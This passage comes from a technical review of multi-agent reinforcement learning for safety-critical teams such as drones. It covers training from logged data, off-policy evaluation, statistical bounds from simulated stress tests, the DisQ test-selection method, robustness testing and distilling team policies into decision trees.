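*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2026) compared components instead of named methods, in 16,384 training runs. The rule for learning values made little difference compared with how the agents' values were combined into a team value and how the policy was derived from it. A QMIX-style mixing network came first or second in 17 of 24 configurations, but only when the values were rescaled during training. Without rescaling, its estimates exploded even on expert data. Weighted imitation was more reliable than following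 the critic's gradient, because a small deviation by one agent can produce a joint action that is not in the log.

Formanek and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their gradient-following baseline scored 3,553 on Hopper but only 1,031 on the Ant expert data, half of OMIGA's score on that data.

Lee and colleagues report the best result for each combination across several settings, so an operator would again have to choose a setting without knowing which would perform best. They also note that their benchmarks have dense rewards, so the recipe may not carry over to sparse or delayed ones.

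Imitation alone also did well in *MARL-GPT* (2026), which trains one large model on several games. Versions trained only to imitate beat the full method at finding paths for many agents. Researchers can now compare methods on the same data. In *Putting Data at the Centre of Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Formanek, Beyers and colleagues (2024) converted over 80 datasets to a common format after finding that most papers generated their own. But these rankings come from games and simulations, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods would work with records from a real grid.

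### When the log holds only outcomes

Many logs record only one result per episode, such as whether a mission succeeded. A thousand missions by five drones contain up to a million individual choices but only a thousand results. The learner does not explore to find successes, because it can use only those, if any, already in the log. Training can replay each episode as often as necessary to carry the final reward back to the early steps. Credit assignment is still as hard as before, because the learner cannot repeat a mission with one action changed.

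The simplest way to use such a log is to imitate the successful episodes, but this also copies mistakes that happened not to cause failure. Return decomposition can estimate a reward for each step from an episode's result.

*O-MAPL* (2025) needs only comparisons between episodes. It is the source of IMAP's reward model, and it fits the same kind of $q$ and $v$ values so that preferred episodes score higher. IMAP then collects new experience, whereas O-MAPL uses only the log and trains each agent by weighted imitation, giving more weight to actions with above-average local values. A log with 990 successes and 10 failures offers 9,900 usable pairs, but every pair includes one of the same ten failures, so the model may learn accidental features of those missions, such as the weather.

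*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PRESA, a method that uses separate feedback for preference and safety. It learns from preference comparisons between short stretches of behaviour and from a safe or unsafe label for each stretch, without rewards or costs per step. PRESA raises the probability of the actions in safe stretches and lowers it in unsafe ones, weighting the two groups to balance them. If there are 9,990 safe stretches and 10 unsafe ones, and both groups have equal total weight, each unsafe stretch counts 999 times as much as a safe one. This gives rare failures more influence without adding to their variety. Gong and colleagues tested PRESA only on single agents.

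### Careful operators leave few failures

A log from a well-run plant contains little information about accidents. If operators always brake a drone 20 metres from an obstacle, the log has no data on what happens when it brakes at 10. Rewarding speed can still push a learned policy towards braking that late.

Operators' caution can also make safe actions look dangerous. Suppose operators fly fast in calm weather, with 9 incidents in 9,000 missions, and slowly in storms, with 10 incidents in 1,000. If the log doesn't record the wind, slow flight appears ten times as risky as fast flight. A policy trained on this log may speed up in a storm. More data of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise, so engineers need to ask operators what information they used to choose their speed.

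Near misses are much more common than collisions, so they help if the log stores distances rather than a yes-or-no collision flag. Engineers can also add simulated failures, but that means depending on the simulator again.

### Offline learning with safety limits

Offline safe learning assumes that each logged step has a cost as well as a reward. The recent methods below have been tested only on single agents, so their results don't yet cover a team's joint actions.

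*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for safety first and reward second. Both phases use implicit Q-learning, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced. In the safety phase, the policy imitates logged actions weighted by $e^{-k A_c}$, where $A_c$ is how much more an action costs than usual in that state and $k$ sets how strongly cost affects the weight. With $k = 1$, an action that costs 1 point less than usual counts 2.7 times as much as one with the usual cost. The reward phase then fine-tunes the same network, with a multiplier that penalises high cost.

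Yang and colleagues report fewer violations and better task performance than constrained baselines. But the order of priority is less strict than the name suggests, because they assume that fine-tuning preserves what was learned in the first phase, and the limit applies only to the average cost.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks at individual states instead. Its method, FOCAL, learns a hazard value that predicts the worst future violation. It assigns −1 to safe states and 25 to violations, and treats a state as feasible if the predicted hazard is at most zero. The violation value is much larger to counteract discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, FOCAL marks a state as infeasible if an unavoidable violation is up to 324 steps ahead. With a violation value of 1, the limit would be 68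 steps.

FOCAL trains the policy to increase reward in feasible states and reduce hazard in infeasible ones, keeping its actions close to the logged ones in both. At run time, it samples actions more narrowly as the predicted hazard rises. Keswani and colleagues report that it met the cost limits on every task they tested.

FOCAL follows the critic's gradient because weighted imitation magnifies the critic's errors. With a temperature of 1, if the critic overrates an action by 3 points, weighted imitation gives that action about 20 times the weight it should have. Lee and colleagues found the gradient approach less reliable in teams. FOCAL's design may therefore be a poor starting point for a multi-agent version, and it would need testing before anyone relied on it.

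Neither method works on a log with no recorded violations. In LexiSafe, every cost advantage is zero, so the safety phase becomes plain imitation. In FOCAL, the hazard value is −1 everywhere, so every state counts as feasible and the policy samples its actions as widely as possible.

Constrained training also requires an estimate of whether the current policy meets its cost limit, but the log records only the old policy's costs. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the usual estimates highly unstable. Their method avoids a separate estimate at each update by using a bandit algorithm to choose among a few fixed penalty weights for cost. Two weights were effective, and more than five brought little further benefit.

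### Estimating a policy's performance without running it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another policy collected. There are three main approaches.

**Importance sampling** reweights logged episodes by how much more likely they would be under the new policy:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} G_j \prod_{t}\prod_{i} \frac{\pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\beta_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}.$$

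$G_j$ is the return of episode $j$. The estimate is right on average if the logging probabilities are known and the old controller had some chance of taking each action that the new policy might take. A rule-based controller that always takes the same action in a given situation fails the second condition.

The difficulty is the variance. Take a drone that chose between two actions with equal probability in the log and now chooses them with probabilities of 55% and 45%. The second moment of the ratio, its average square, is

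$$\frac{0.55^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.45^2}{0.5} = 1.01.$$

Five drones over 200 steps make 1,000 such choices. If the ratios are independent, their second moments multiply, giving $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$. Dividing the number of logged episodes by this figure gives roughly how many ordinary episodes they are worth, so 100,000 are worth about five. For a single drone, the figure is $1.01^{200} \approx 7.3$, and the same log is worth about 13,700 episodes. If the five drones change their probabilities to 60% and 40%, the second moment per choice is 1.04 and the product is about $10^{17}$.

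A common refinement weights each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step. This helps when rewards come early, but a reward at the end of the mission is still weighted by all 1,000 ratios. Dividing by the sum of the weights reduces the estimate's variance but adds some bias. Five episodes' worth of information is still too little to estimate a collision rate of one in 10,000.

**Fitted evaluation** learns the new policy's value function from the log by repeating

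$$Q(s,\mathbf{a}) \leftarrow r + \gamma \sum_{\mathbf{a}'} \pi(\mathbf{a}' \mid s')\, Q(s',\mathbf{a}')$$

and then averages the values of the starting states. It has no product of ratios, so its variance is much lower. But it asks for the values of the new team's joint actions, including those that appear in 0.032% of the data or not at all. The estimate can be stable and wrong, and if the same critic trained the policy, it is likely to overrate exactly the actions that the policy learned to choose.

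**Model-based estimates** come from running the new policy in a learned model of the environment. Engineers can inspect the simulated missions, but errors accumulate over each one. If the model is right at 99.9% of steps, independently, only 82% of 200-step missions are free of errors. A model trained on a log without collisions has also not learned what leads to one. One safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that MOMA-PPO does this when training a team inside a learned model.

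Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted value and use importance weights to correct its errors. They work well when the fitted value is nearly right, but for a long team mission the correction reintroduces large weights. When the three approaches give widely different estimates, the logged data are probably insufficient to judge the policy.

### Checks before any online step

The first check is whether the training data cover the joint actions the trained agents would choose. Engineers can hold back part of the log, run the trained policies on the situations in it, and count how often the training data contain a similar joint action in a similar situation. A high average match rate can hide gaps, so they should look separately at situations where a mistake would be dangerous. Where there are almost no matches, the agents need the old controller as a fallback.

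The second is a comparison with behaviour cloning, which Formanek and colleagues recommend as a baseline because it is hard to beat on good data. Both methods should use the same log and observations, with the training length fixed in advance. If a complicated method shows no clear advantage over behaviour cloning, the operator has no reason to accept its extra risk.

When engineers choose the policy with the highest estimated score, that estimate is likely to be too high. If 20 policies all have a true score of 70 and the estimates have a standard error of 5, the highest estimate will be about 79. Engineers should therefore choose a policy using one part of the log and estimate its score again using another.

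The choice should also depend on the lower bound of each estimate's confidence interval. Suppose the existing controller scores 72, policy A has an estimate of 85 with a lower bound of 60, and policy B has an estimate of 76 with a lower bound of 73. B is the better candidate because its lower bound exceeds the existing controller's score, provided that the upper bound on its collision estimate is also acceptable. A policy that passes both tests can move to a staged release with the safety filter still in place, and if none passes, the existing controller stays in use.

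## Testing the trained team for failures

Before a staged release, engineers can run the trained team in a simulator many thousands of times and look for situations where it fails. Unlike a log, a simulator shows how the new policies behave, including after their own mistakes.

### What counts as a failure

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a test case as a valid start state, such as the positions of the drones and their targets. To run the test, the engineer lets the trained team act from that state for one episode. If wind, sensor noise or message loss varies at random, the test case should also fix their values. A failure oracle is the rule for deciding whether the episode failed.

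A coordination failure occurs when agents make incompatible choices, rather than when one agent is unable to act well alone. For example, two drones that meet head-on may swerve into the same gap, even if each chose the action it assigned the highest value. A drone that flies into a wall on its own has failed individually. The two kinds of failure may need different repairs, because better obstacle avoidance in either drone may not fix the head-on case.

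Average return is a poor way to judge whether a team is safe. In the drone task, a team that collides once and finishes at step 90 scores 128.1, slightly more than the 128.0 scored by a team that finishes at step 200 without a collision. One collision in every hundred missions lowers the average by 0.01 points, as much as one extra step per mission.

A safety oracle should therefore check for the event itself, such as two drones in one cell or a broken temporal-logic rule. A monitor automaton can do this, but it shows only whether the event happened. Many search methods also need a margin, which measures how close a run came to failing. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) computes this margin from the temporal-logic formula for a simulated car that changes lanes. If vehicles must stay at least 2 metres apart, a run with a smallest gap of 2.3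 metres has a margin of 0.3, and one with a smallest gap of 1.5 metres has a margin of −0.5.

### What clean simulations prove

If each episode fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a team completes 10,000 test episodes without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in a million episodes takes about three million episodes without a failure, or 35 days of computing at one episode per second. If the team fails in one of $n$ episodes, the bound rises from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so the same claim would need 4.7 million episodes. Engineers should choose the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the bound looks good makes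 the bound too low. If they retrain the team after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

The bound also holds only for the conditions that the simulator samples. If 10,000 episodes reuse the same 100 start states, they give little more evidence about failures that depend on the start state than 100 episodes would.

Estimating a small failure rate $p$ takes even more episodes than bounding it. A relative standard error of $\varepsilon$ requires about $(1-p)/(p\,\varepsilon^2)$ episodes, or 100 million if $p$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is 10%.

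### Reaching rare failures with fewer runs

Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* separates three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Importance sampling and splitting mainly help with the third.

**Importance sampling** makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a team crashes only if a strong gust hits at two particular moments, each with probability 0.01, so the crash rate is one in 10,000. If the simulator raises each probability to 0.5, a quarter of the runs crash. Each crash gets a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^2 = 0.0004$, and $0.25 \times 0.0004 = 0.0001$ recovers the true rate. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 5.5% of the crash rate. Plain simulation would need 3.3 million runs for the same precision.

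The engineer has to know which disturbances to make more common. If the team can crash after either a gust or a lost message, but the sampler concentrates on gusts, the estimate may entirely leave out crashes caused by lost messages. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this problem on a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. Samplers that rarely tried extreme values missed the third region and gave biased estimates, while a sampler that tried them more often found it.

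**Splitting** leaves the disturbances alone and restarts the simulation from its most dangerous moments. Suppose one mission in ten brings two drones within 16 metres of each other, one in ten of those brings them within 8 metres, and so on through 4, 2 and 1 metres to contact. The probability of contact is then

$$0.1^6 = 0.000001.$$

An engineer can estimate each factor from 1,000 runs that start where earlier runs reached the previous level. Under ideal conditions, these 6,000 partial runs give a standard error of about 23%. Plain simulation would need more than 18 million full runs to match that. The simulator must save and restore everything that affects the rest of a run, including the memory of each drone's policy.

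*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of importance splitting depends strongly on the choice of levels. Distance alone is a weak measure of danger, since two drones 4 metres apart and separating are safer than two 8 metres apart and closing fast.

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used time to collision instead. The researchers tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, in ten-second simulations with five other vehicles. Their version of splitting sets its levels as the test proceeds, by ranking the runs by danger, discarding the safest and replacing them with varied copies of the others. This reduced the variance of the estimate up to tenfold for the rarest events, but plain simulation was more efficient for events more common than about one in 1,000. The researchers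 then trained an importance sampler on the failures they had found, which reduced the variance about a hundredfold.

The estimated rate was one dangerous event in 10,000 simulations. This rate doesn't describe real cars, because the simulated system lacked the radar that most of those cars use, and the result depends on the model of other drivers. In one type of failure, sunlight blinded the camera and the vision system correctly reported high uncertainty, but the planner used that information poorly and accelerated into the car ahead. Testing either component alone would have missed this, just as testing drones individually misses failures caused by their interactions.

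### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a loop in which a learning algorithm chooses the disturbances at each step, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles. The simulator applies them, lets the system under test act, and returns how likely the disturbances were and whether a failure has occurred.

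The reward favours likely failures. In its usual form, set out in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), it penalises a run that ends without a failure in proportion to how far the run was from one. It also gives a higher score to likelier disturbances, typically through the logarithm of their probability. A crash that needs one gust with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6, while one that needs ten independent sensor errors with a probability of 0.1 each scores −23. The designer has to scale the distance penalty, or a harmless run that ends 3 metres from a collision could score −3, which is higher than either crash.

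In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft. They also searched for cases in which the new system failed but its predecessor did not. The same comparison would suit a learned team about to replace an existing controller.

For larger teams, the thesis *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* splits the search into smaller problems, solves each separately and combines the results. A natural way to split the search for a team of five drones would be by its ten pairs, but engineers would still have to search for failures that require three drones.

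If testers search specifically for crashes and find 50 in 1,000 runs, the team's crash rate is not necessarily 5%. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that probabilities may be misleading when testers speed up testing. A search that finds no crashes also doesn't prove that the team is safe, because proof would require an exhaustive check of a model.

### DisQ: choosing tests by disagreement

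Stress testing involves running many episodes to find where the team fails. DisQ, a method by Gross and colleagues, uses only the start state to decide whether an episode is worth running. Agents that share a reward should estimate roughly the same return from the same state, so a large disagreement suggests that they may not coordinate well.

1. A generator proposes a start state $s$, either at random or by a genetic search, which recombines and mutates the starting positions that led to the lowest returns.
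2. Each agent computes the highest Q-value among its actions, given its own observation $o_i$.
3. DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \Big|\max_{a} Q_i(o_i,a) - \max_{a} Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|.$$

4. If $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$, the state has a Q-value gap and the team runs the episode. Otherwise DisQ discards the state.

If three agents' highest values are −40, −42 and −47, the pairwise differences are 2, 5 and 7, so $D(s) = 14$. With a threshold of 10, the team would run this test.

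Gross and colleagues set $\lambda$ at the 90th percentile of the first 25 start states, so that about a tenth of random states should pass. With so few samples, the share that actually passed was usually between 4% and 25%. Engineers could quickly calibrate $\lambda$ on thousands of states, since computing $D(s)$ doesn't require running an episode.

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four simulated environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents cover landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to reach. Coin Collector and Knight Wizard Zombies are small grid games for two agents. They trained one set of teams centrally, with all agents sharing one Q-network, and another set with a separate network for each agent, which made 16 configurations. Each search was limited to 1,000 episodes, and they repeated it 25 times.

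An episode counted as a failure if its return was among the lowest 5% under random testing. Ties pushed this baseline above 5% in some games. The table gives the percentage of executed episodes that failed in eight of the configurations:

| Configuration | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, shared network | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | **18.2** |
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | **22.7** |
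| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | **20.3** |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | **20.7** | 5.9 |
| Simple Spread, 4 agents, shared | 5.0 | 7.0 | **27.2** | 26.4 |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents, separate | 5.0 | 6.6 | **16.3** | 14.3 |
| Coin Collector, shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | **25.0** |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | **5.7** | 5.2 |

The versions with DisQ ran only 11–39% of the episodes in the budget. Adding DisQ to random search raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 configurations. Adding it to genetic search raised the rate in 8 and lowered it in the other 8, so DisQ clearly improves on random testing but not on a search that already looks for low returns. The genetic search could have been stronger, because it controlled only the starting positions and redrew everything else at random.

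In Coin Collector with a shared network, genetic search with DisQ nearly tripled the failure rate, but average return also rose by 29%. A tester who looked only at average return would have concluded that these cases were easier.

### Where DisQ fails

DisQ made no useful difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in return, compared with 7.0% in Simple Spread with two agents. In Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, random search found fewer failures with DisQ than without it. The same happened with two agents after a tenth of the central training, presumably because the Q-values were still inaccurate. The failure rate in that case was 2.7% with DisQ and 5.0% without it.

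Many failures show no disagreement at the start. In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, 22% of failures showed disagreement at the start, 60% showed it only later and 18% never showed it. With a shared network, 74% of failures never showed it. Gross and colleagues suggest monitoring disagreement during the episode, but disagreement at any point made failure more likely only with separate networks.

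Agents can also collide when their highest Q-values agree. In the head-on case, both drones have the same highest Q-value, so the gap between the two values is zero and DisQ would discard the state.

DisQ needs a separate value estimate from each agent. MAPPO usually uses a shared critic that does not estimate the value of individual actions, so DisQ cannot test the drone team that Farooq and Iqbal trained with MAPPO. QMIX gives each agent its own values, but training fits only their combination to the return, so a difference between two agents' values does not necessarily mean that the agents disagree.

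The reward-based oracle is the most serious limitation for safety. Gross and colleagues checked it against collisions in Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks. Collisions occurred in 48% of the episodes it counted as failures and in 22% of the others. Since only about 5% of episodes counted as failures, roughly nine in ten episodes with a collision passed the test. Engineers can replace the oracle with a collision check without changing how DisQ selects states, but they would have to measure again whether the gap predicts collisions.

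### New partners, lost messages and failed agents

All these tests keep the team as it was in training, but deployed teams lose members and messages, and sometimes have to work with agents they did not train with.

Engineers can test agents with unfamiliar partners by combining agents from different training runs. Suppose five runs each produce a pair of drones that pass each other safely, three by swerving left and two by swerving right. Of the 10 ways to mix two runs, 6 pair a left-swerving drone with a right-swerving one, and those drones collide. It is also useful to pair a trained drone with a scripted or human-piloted one.

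**Lost messages.** Engineers should drop both single messages and bursts of consecutive messages. If a simulator loses each message independently with probability 10%, the chance that any given five consecutive messages are all lost is 1 in 100,000, but a blocked radio link can easily cause such a loss. The test should show whether a drone slows down when a teammate's messages stop or flies on as if the way were clear.

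**A failed agent.** A broken drone may stop in the air, disappear or keep following its last command. Testing these three cases for each of five drones at four points in the mission gives 60 combinations, each run from many start states. It is especially important to test a drone that no longer brakes, because some safe controllers calculate the separation between two drones on the assumption that both will brake.

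Engineers can change the test's starting conditions by placing drones closer together, clustering the targets or beginning in the middle of a disturbed mission. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the last of these to measure resilience, which is how well a team does from a disturbed state after the disturbance has ended. Robustness is how well it does while the disturbance continues, and a team can have either quality without the other.

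Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on simulated robot hands, drones, traffic signals and power grids, with 13 types of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. Teams that performed better in normal conditions also coped better with mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe. Teams that withstood one type of disturbance didn't reliably withstand another, and teams that withstood a small disturbance of every agent didn't reliably withstand a larger disturbance of a single agent. Engineers therefore have to test each type separately, on single agents as well as the whole team.

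Training with safety constraints does not remove this need. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that small, deliberately harmful disturbances to some agents' observations substantially raised the safety cost of constrained teams, with little loss of task reward. The result does not cover typical disturbances, but it is another reason to record violations separately from return.

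Engineers should run these tests with the safety filter on, because they will deploy the system that way, and again with it off. If failures appear only with the filter off, the agents depend on the filter to prevent them, and the filter may receive wrong observations.

### Why one good training run proves little

Training starts from random network weights and random exploration, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce different conventions and different failures. If 30% of training runs produce an unsafe team, a single run still has a 70% chance of looking fine. The table gives the highest share of unsafe runs that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, when every run tested was safe:

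| Safe training runs | Unsafe share could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Li and colleagues used five seeds, which is enough to reveal a method that often fails but not one that fails occasionally. Ten seems a reasonable minimum if the operator expects to retrain the team in service. Engineers should report the worst run as well as the average. The 25 repetitions in the DisQ experiments do not count towards the minimum because they repeated the search, not the training.

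Repeating training with different random seeds measures how reliable the training method is. But the operator deploys one particular set of policies, and that set needs thousands of test episodes of its own, even if 20 training runs were all safe. A team chosen as the best of ten needs a second test on new episodes, as do policies chosen from a log.

### Recording a failure for replay

A failure that engineers cannot reproduce is hard to repair. For each one, they should store:

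- the exact versions of the policies, simulator, safety filter and oracle
- the start state and all random seeds
- the disturbances and lost messages at each step
- every agent's observations, memory, messages and actions, before and after filtering
- the step at which the oracle first reported a violation

Fixing the random seeds may not be enough to reproduce a run. OpenPilot's components exchange messages without waiting for one another, so the order of the messages can vary between runs. Norden and colleagues forced the control components to run in a fixed sequence and took the time from the simulator's clock. Small rounding differences between processors can also change an action and then the rest of the episode.

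With the full record, engineers can feed the recorded actions back into the simulator to reproduce a failure and study its cause. They can also replay the same disturbances but let a retrained team choose its own actions, to test whether it avoids the failure. Finally, they can remove disturbances one at a time, keeping only those needed to cause the failure.

Each failure then becomes a permanent test for later versions. But a fixed set of tests becomes less informative with repeated use, because a team can improve on those cases without becoming safer elsewhere. Each new version also needs fresh random episodes and a new search for failures.

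## Explaining what the team does

A failure record contains every agent's actions, but not the reasons for them. Which explanation is useful depends on the decision someone has to make. To decide what to retrain, an engineer looking for a fault needs to know how a policy behaves across many situations. An operator who sees a drone stop in mid-air has seconds to decide whether to take over, and needs to know what the drone is reacting to and what it will do next. An investigator has to work out which choice, by which agent, led to an accident.

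*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers similarly, by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. If the safety filter replaced the policy's action, an explanation of the policy describes an action the drone did not take.

### Distilling a policy into a tree

A decision tree is a set of branching yes-or-no tests, such as whether a teammate is within 3 cells, and each branch ends in an action. Distillation trains a tree to imitate a neural policy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, the method on which most later work builds. It repeats four steps:

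1. Run the latest tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. The first round uses the neural policy instead.
2. Label each state with the action that the neural policy would take there.
3. Add these examples to the earlier ones and draw a training set from the total, choosing states more often if a mistake there is costly.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation. Running the tree itself matters because its small errors lead to states that the neural policy never visits, and the tree has to learn to recover from those states.

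The weight of a state is the gap between its value and the value of the worst action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Suppose the worst move in open space loses 0.5 points, and the worst move near a teammate loses the same 0.5 points plus a collision penalty. One recorded state in 1,000 is near a teammate. If the penalty is 100 points, the weighting raises the share of these states in the training set from 0.1% to 17%. If it is 1 point, as in the drone task, the share rises only to 0.3%. The weighting therefore prioritizes copying collision avoidance only if the reward penalized collisions heavily. If the team's training tracked collisions separately from the reward, engineers would have to add the collision penalty to the weight.

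Policy-gradient methods such as MAPPO don't provide Q-values for single actions, so Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. The weight then depends on how low the probability of the least likely action is. This is a poor measure of danger in states where no action is much more likely than the others.

VIPER produced trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes that played a simplified Pong perfectly and balanced a pole on a cart. These trees were about a tenth the size of those trained without the weighting. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees still did not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

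The tree's tests are the actual rules behind each action only if engineers deploy the tree in place of the network; otherwise, the tree is just a model of the network. A tree whose only input is the current observation cannot copy a policy with memory, unless engineers add inputs such as the number of steps since a teammate's last message.

### Trees that have to work together

In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended VIPER to teams in two ways. IVIPER trains each agent's decision tree separately, with neural policies controlling its teammates, while MAVIPER trains the trees together. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) introduced HYDRAVIPER in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*. It uses one shared training set for the team but fits each tree separately.

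The three methods can give very different weights to the same state. Suppose two drones are approaching each other. The team's value is 10 if at least one brakes and −90 if neither does, and both neural policies brake.

| Method | Assumption about the teammate | Weight of the state |
|---|---|---|
| IVIPER | It brakes, as its neural policy would | 0 |
| MAVIPER | It is equally likely to brake or not | 50 |
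| HYDRAVIPER | Both drones may choose the worst joint action | 100 |

This state has a weight of zero, so IVIPER never trains on it, and either tree may fail to brake there. That is harmless when the tree's teammate is a neural network, but not when the teammate is another tree with the same fault.

MAVIPER also grows the trees one level at a time. Before each split, it fits provisional full-depth trees to predict what the teammates' finished trees will do, and discards examples where too few of those trees are predicted to choose correctly. This takes a lot of computation. HYDRAVIPER saves time by collecting new data only to replace states where the team's choice hardly matters, and by using a bandit algorithm to allocate most validation runs to the most promising trees.

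Chen and colleagues compared the methods on two small coordination games and on simulations of traffic corridors in Cologne (three signalised junctions) and Ingolstadt (seven). Each tree had at most four levels of tests. The table gives the average result and, in brackets, the computing time in minutes.

| Task | Neural policies | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty | 122.7 | 160.9 (41) | 144.4 (353) | 144.5 (3) |
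| Physical deception, reward | 8.2 | 6.9 (34) | 7.7 (196) | 7.7 (20) |
| Cologne, queue length | 18.9 | 22.1 (564) | 25.9 (625) | 16.7 (228) |
| Ingolstadt, queue length | 23.0 | 21.5 (1,262) | 24.3 (872) | 19.8 (187) |

Higher values are better only for physical deception. HYDRAVIPER matched or beat the other tree methods in far less time. In Cologne, a tree trained only to imitate recordings of the neural policies had an average queue of 138, which shows how much the repeated collection and weighting matter.

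In cooperative navigation, the HYDRAVIPER trees had an 18% higher penalty than the neural policies. The penalty combines distance from the targets with collisions, so a higher penalty does not necessarily mean more collisions. Engineers who want to deploy the trees have to test them for failures again.

HYDRAVIPER searches for the worst joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size. Splitting the seven Ingolstadt junctions into two neighbouring groups reduced the largest set of joint actions from 1,944 to 72 and cut the running time by 20%, without hurting performance.

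Chen and colleagues measured performance and computing time but didn't test whether people understood the trees. A tree with four levels has at most 15 tests and 16 endpoints, which one person can read. Seven such trees have up to 268 million combinations of endpoints, so reading each tree separately doesn't show what the team will do.

### Rules learned from behaviour

Inductive logic programming produces rules instead of a tree. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to teams trained with MAPPO. An engineer first defines features, such as the direction and distance of the nearest requested shelf. The system then translates recorded states and actions into logical facts and searches for a short set of rules that accounts for the actions. One such rule was that a warehouse robot moves forward when it is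 carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

The rules were readable but covered little of what the robots did. Veronese and colleagues measured an activation rate, the share of an agent's actions that the rules also recommend in the same state. In the warehouse, this rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Loading a shelf was much easier to capture than movement, partly because a robot can replace a right turn with three left turns. Another reason may be that the listed features leave out the direction the robot is facing.

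Even a high activation rate can mislead, because it doesn't count cases where a rule recommends an action that the agent doesn't take. For example, a rule to move forward in every state would match 100% of the agent's forward moves without explaining why the agent made them.

The rules can still help an engineer compare agents. In a game where two agents defend a target from a third, the defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from their opponent's, probably because each defender covered a different landmark. In the warehouse, the actions prescribed by the two robots' rules became more similar during training, but the wording stayed different. The same behaviour can therefore have several plausible descriptions, and agreement with the robot's actions does not show which is right.

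### When a close copy misleads

Fidelity is the share of sampled states in which the simpler model chooses the same action as the original policy. A high average can hide frequent disagreement in rare dangerous states:

| States | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other drone nearby | 199,600 | 800 | 99.6% |
| Close encounter | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| All | 200,000 | 1,000 | 99.5% |

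An engineer who relies on this tree to understand how the drones avoid one another will be wrong half the time. Fidelity should therefore be reported separately for close encounters, low batteries and lost messages, with enough samples of each.

Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking two policies by fidelity can put the worse one first. In their example, one simple policy almost always agrees with the neural policy but loses the entire reward through a single wrong choice, while another disagrees at a substantial share of steps and loses almost no reward.

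Small disagreements between trees and their neural policies also accumulate across a team. If each of five trees independently matches its policy at 99% of steps, all five match at about 95% of steps. The chance that they all match throughout a 200-step mission is about 1 in 23,000.

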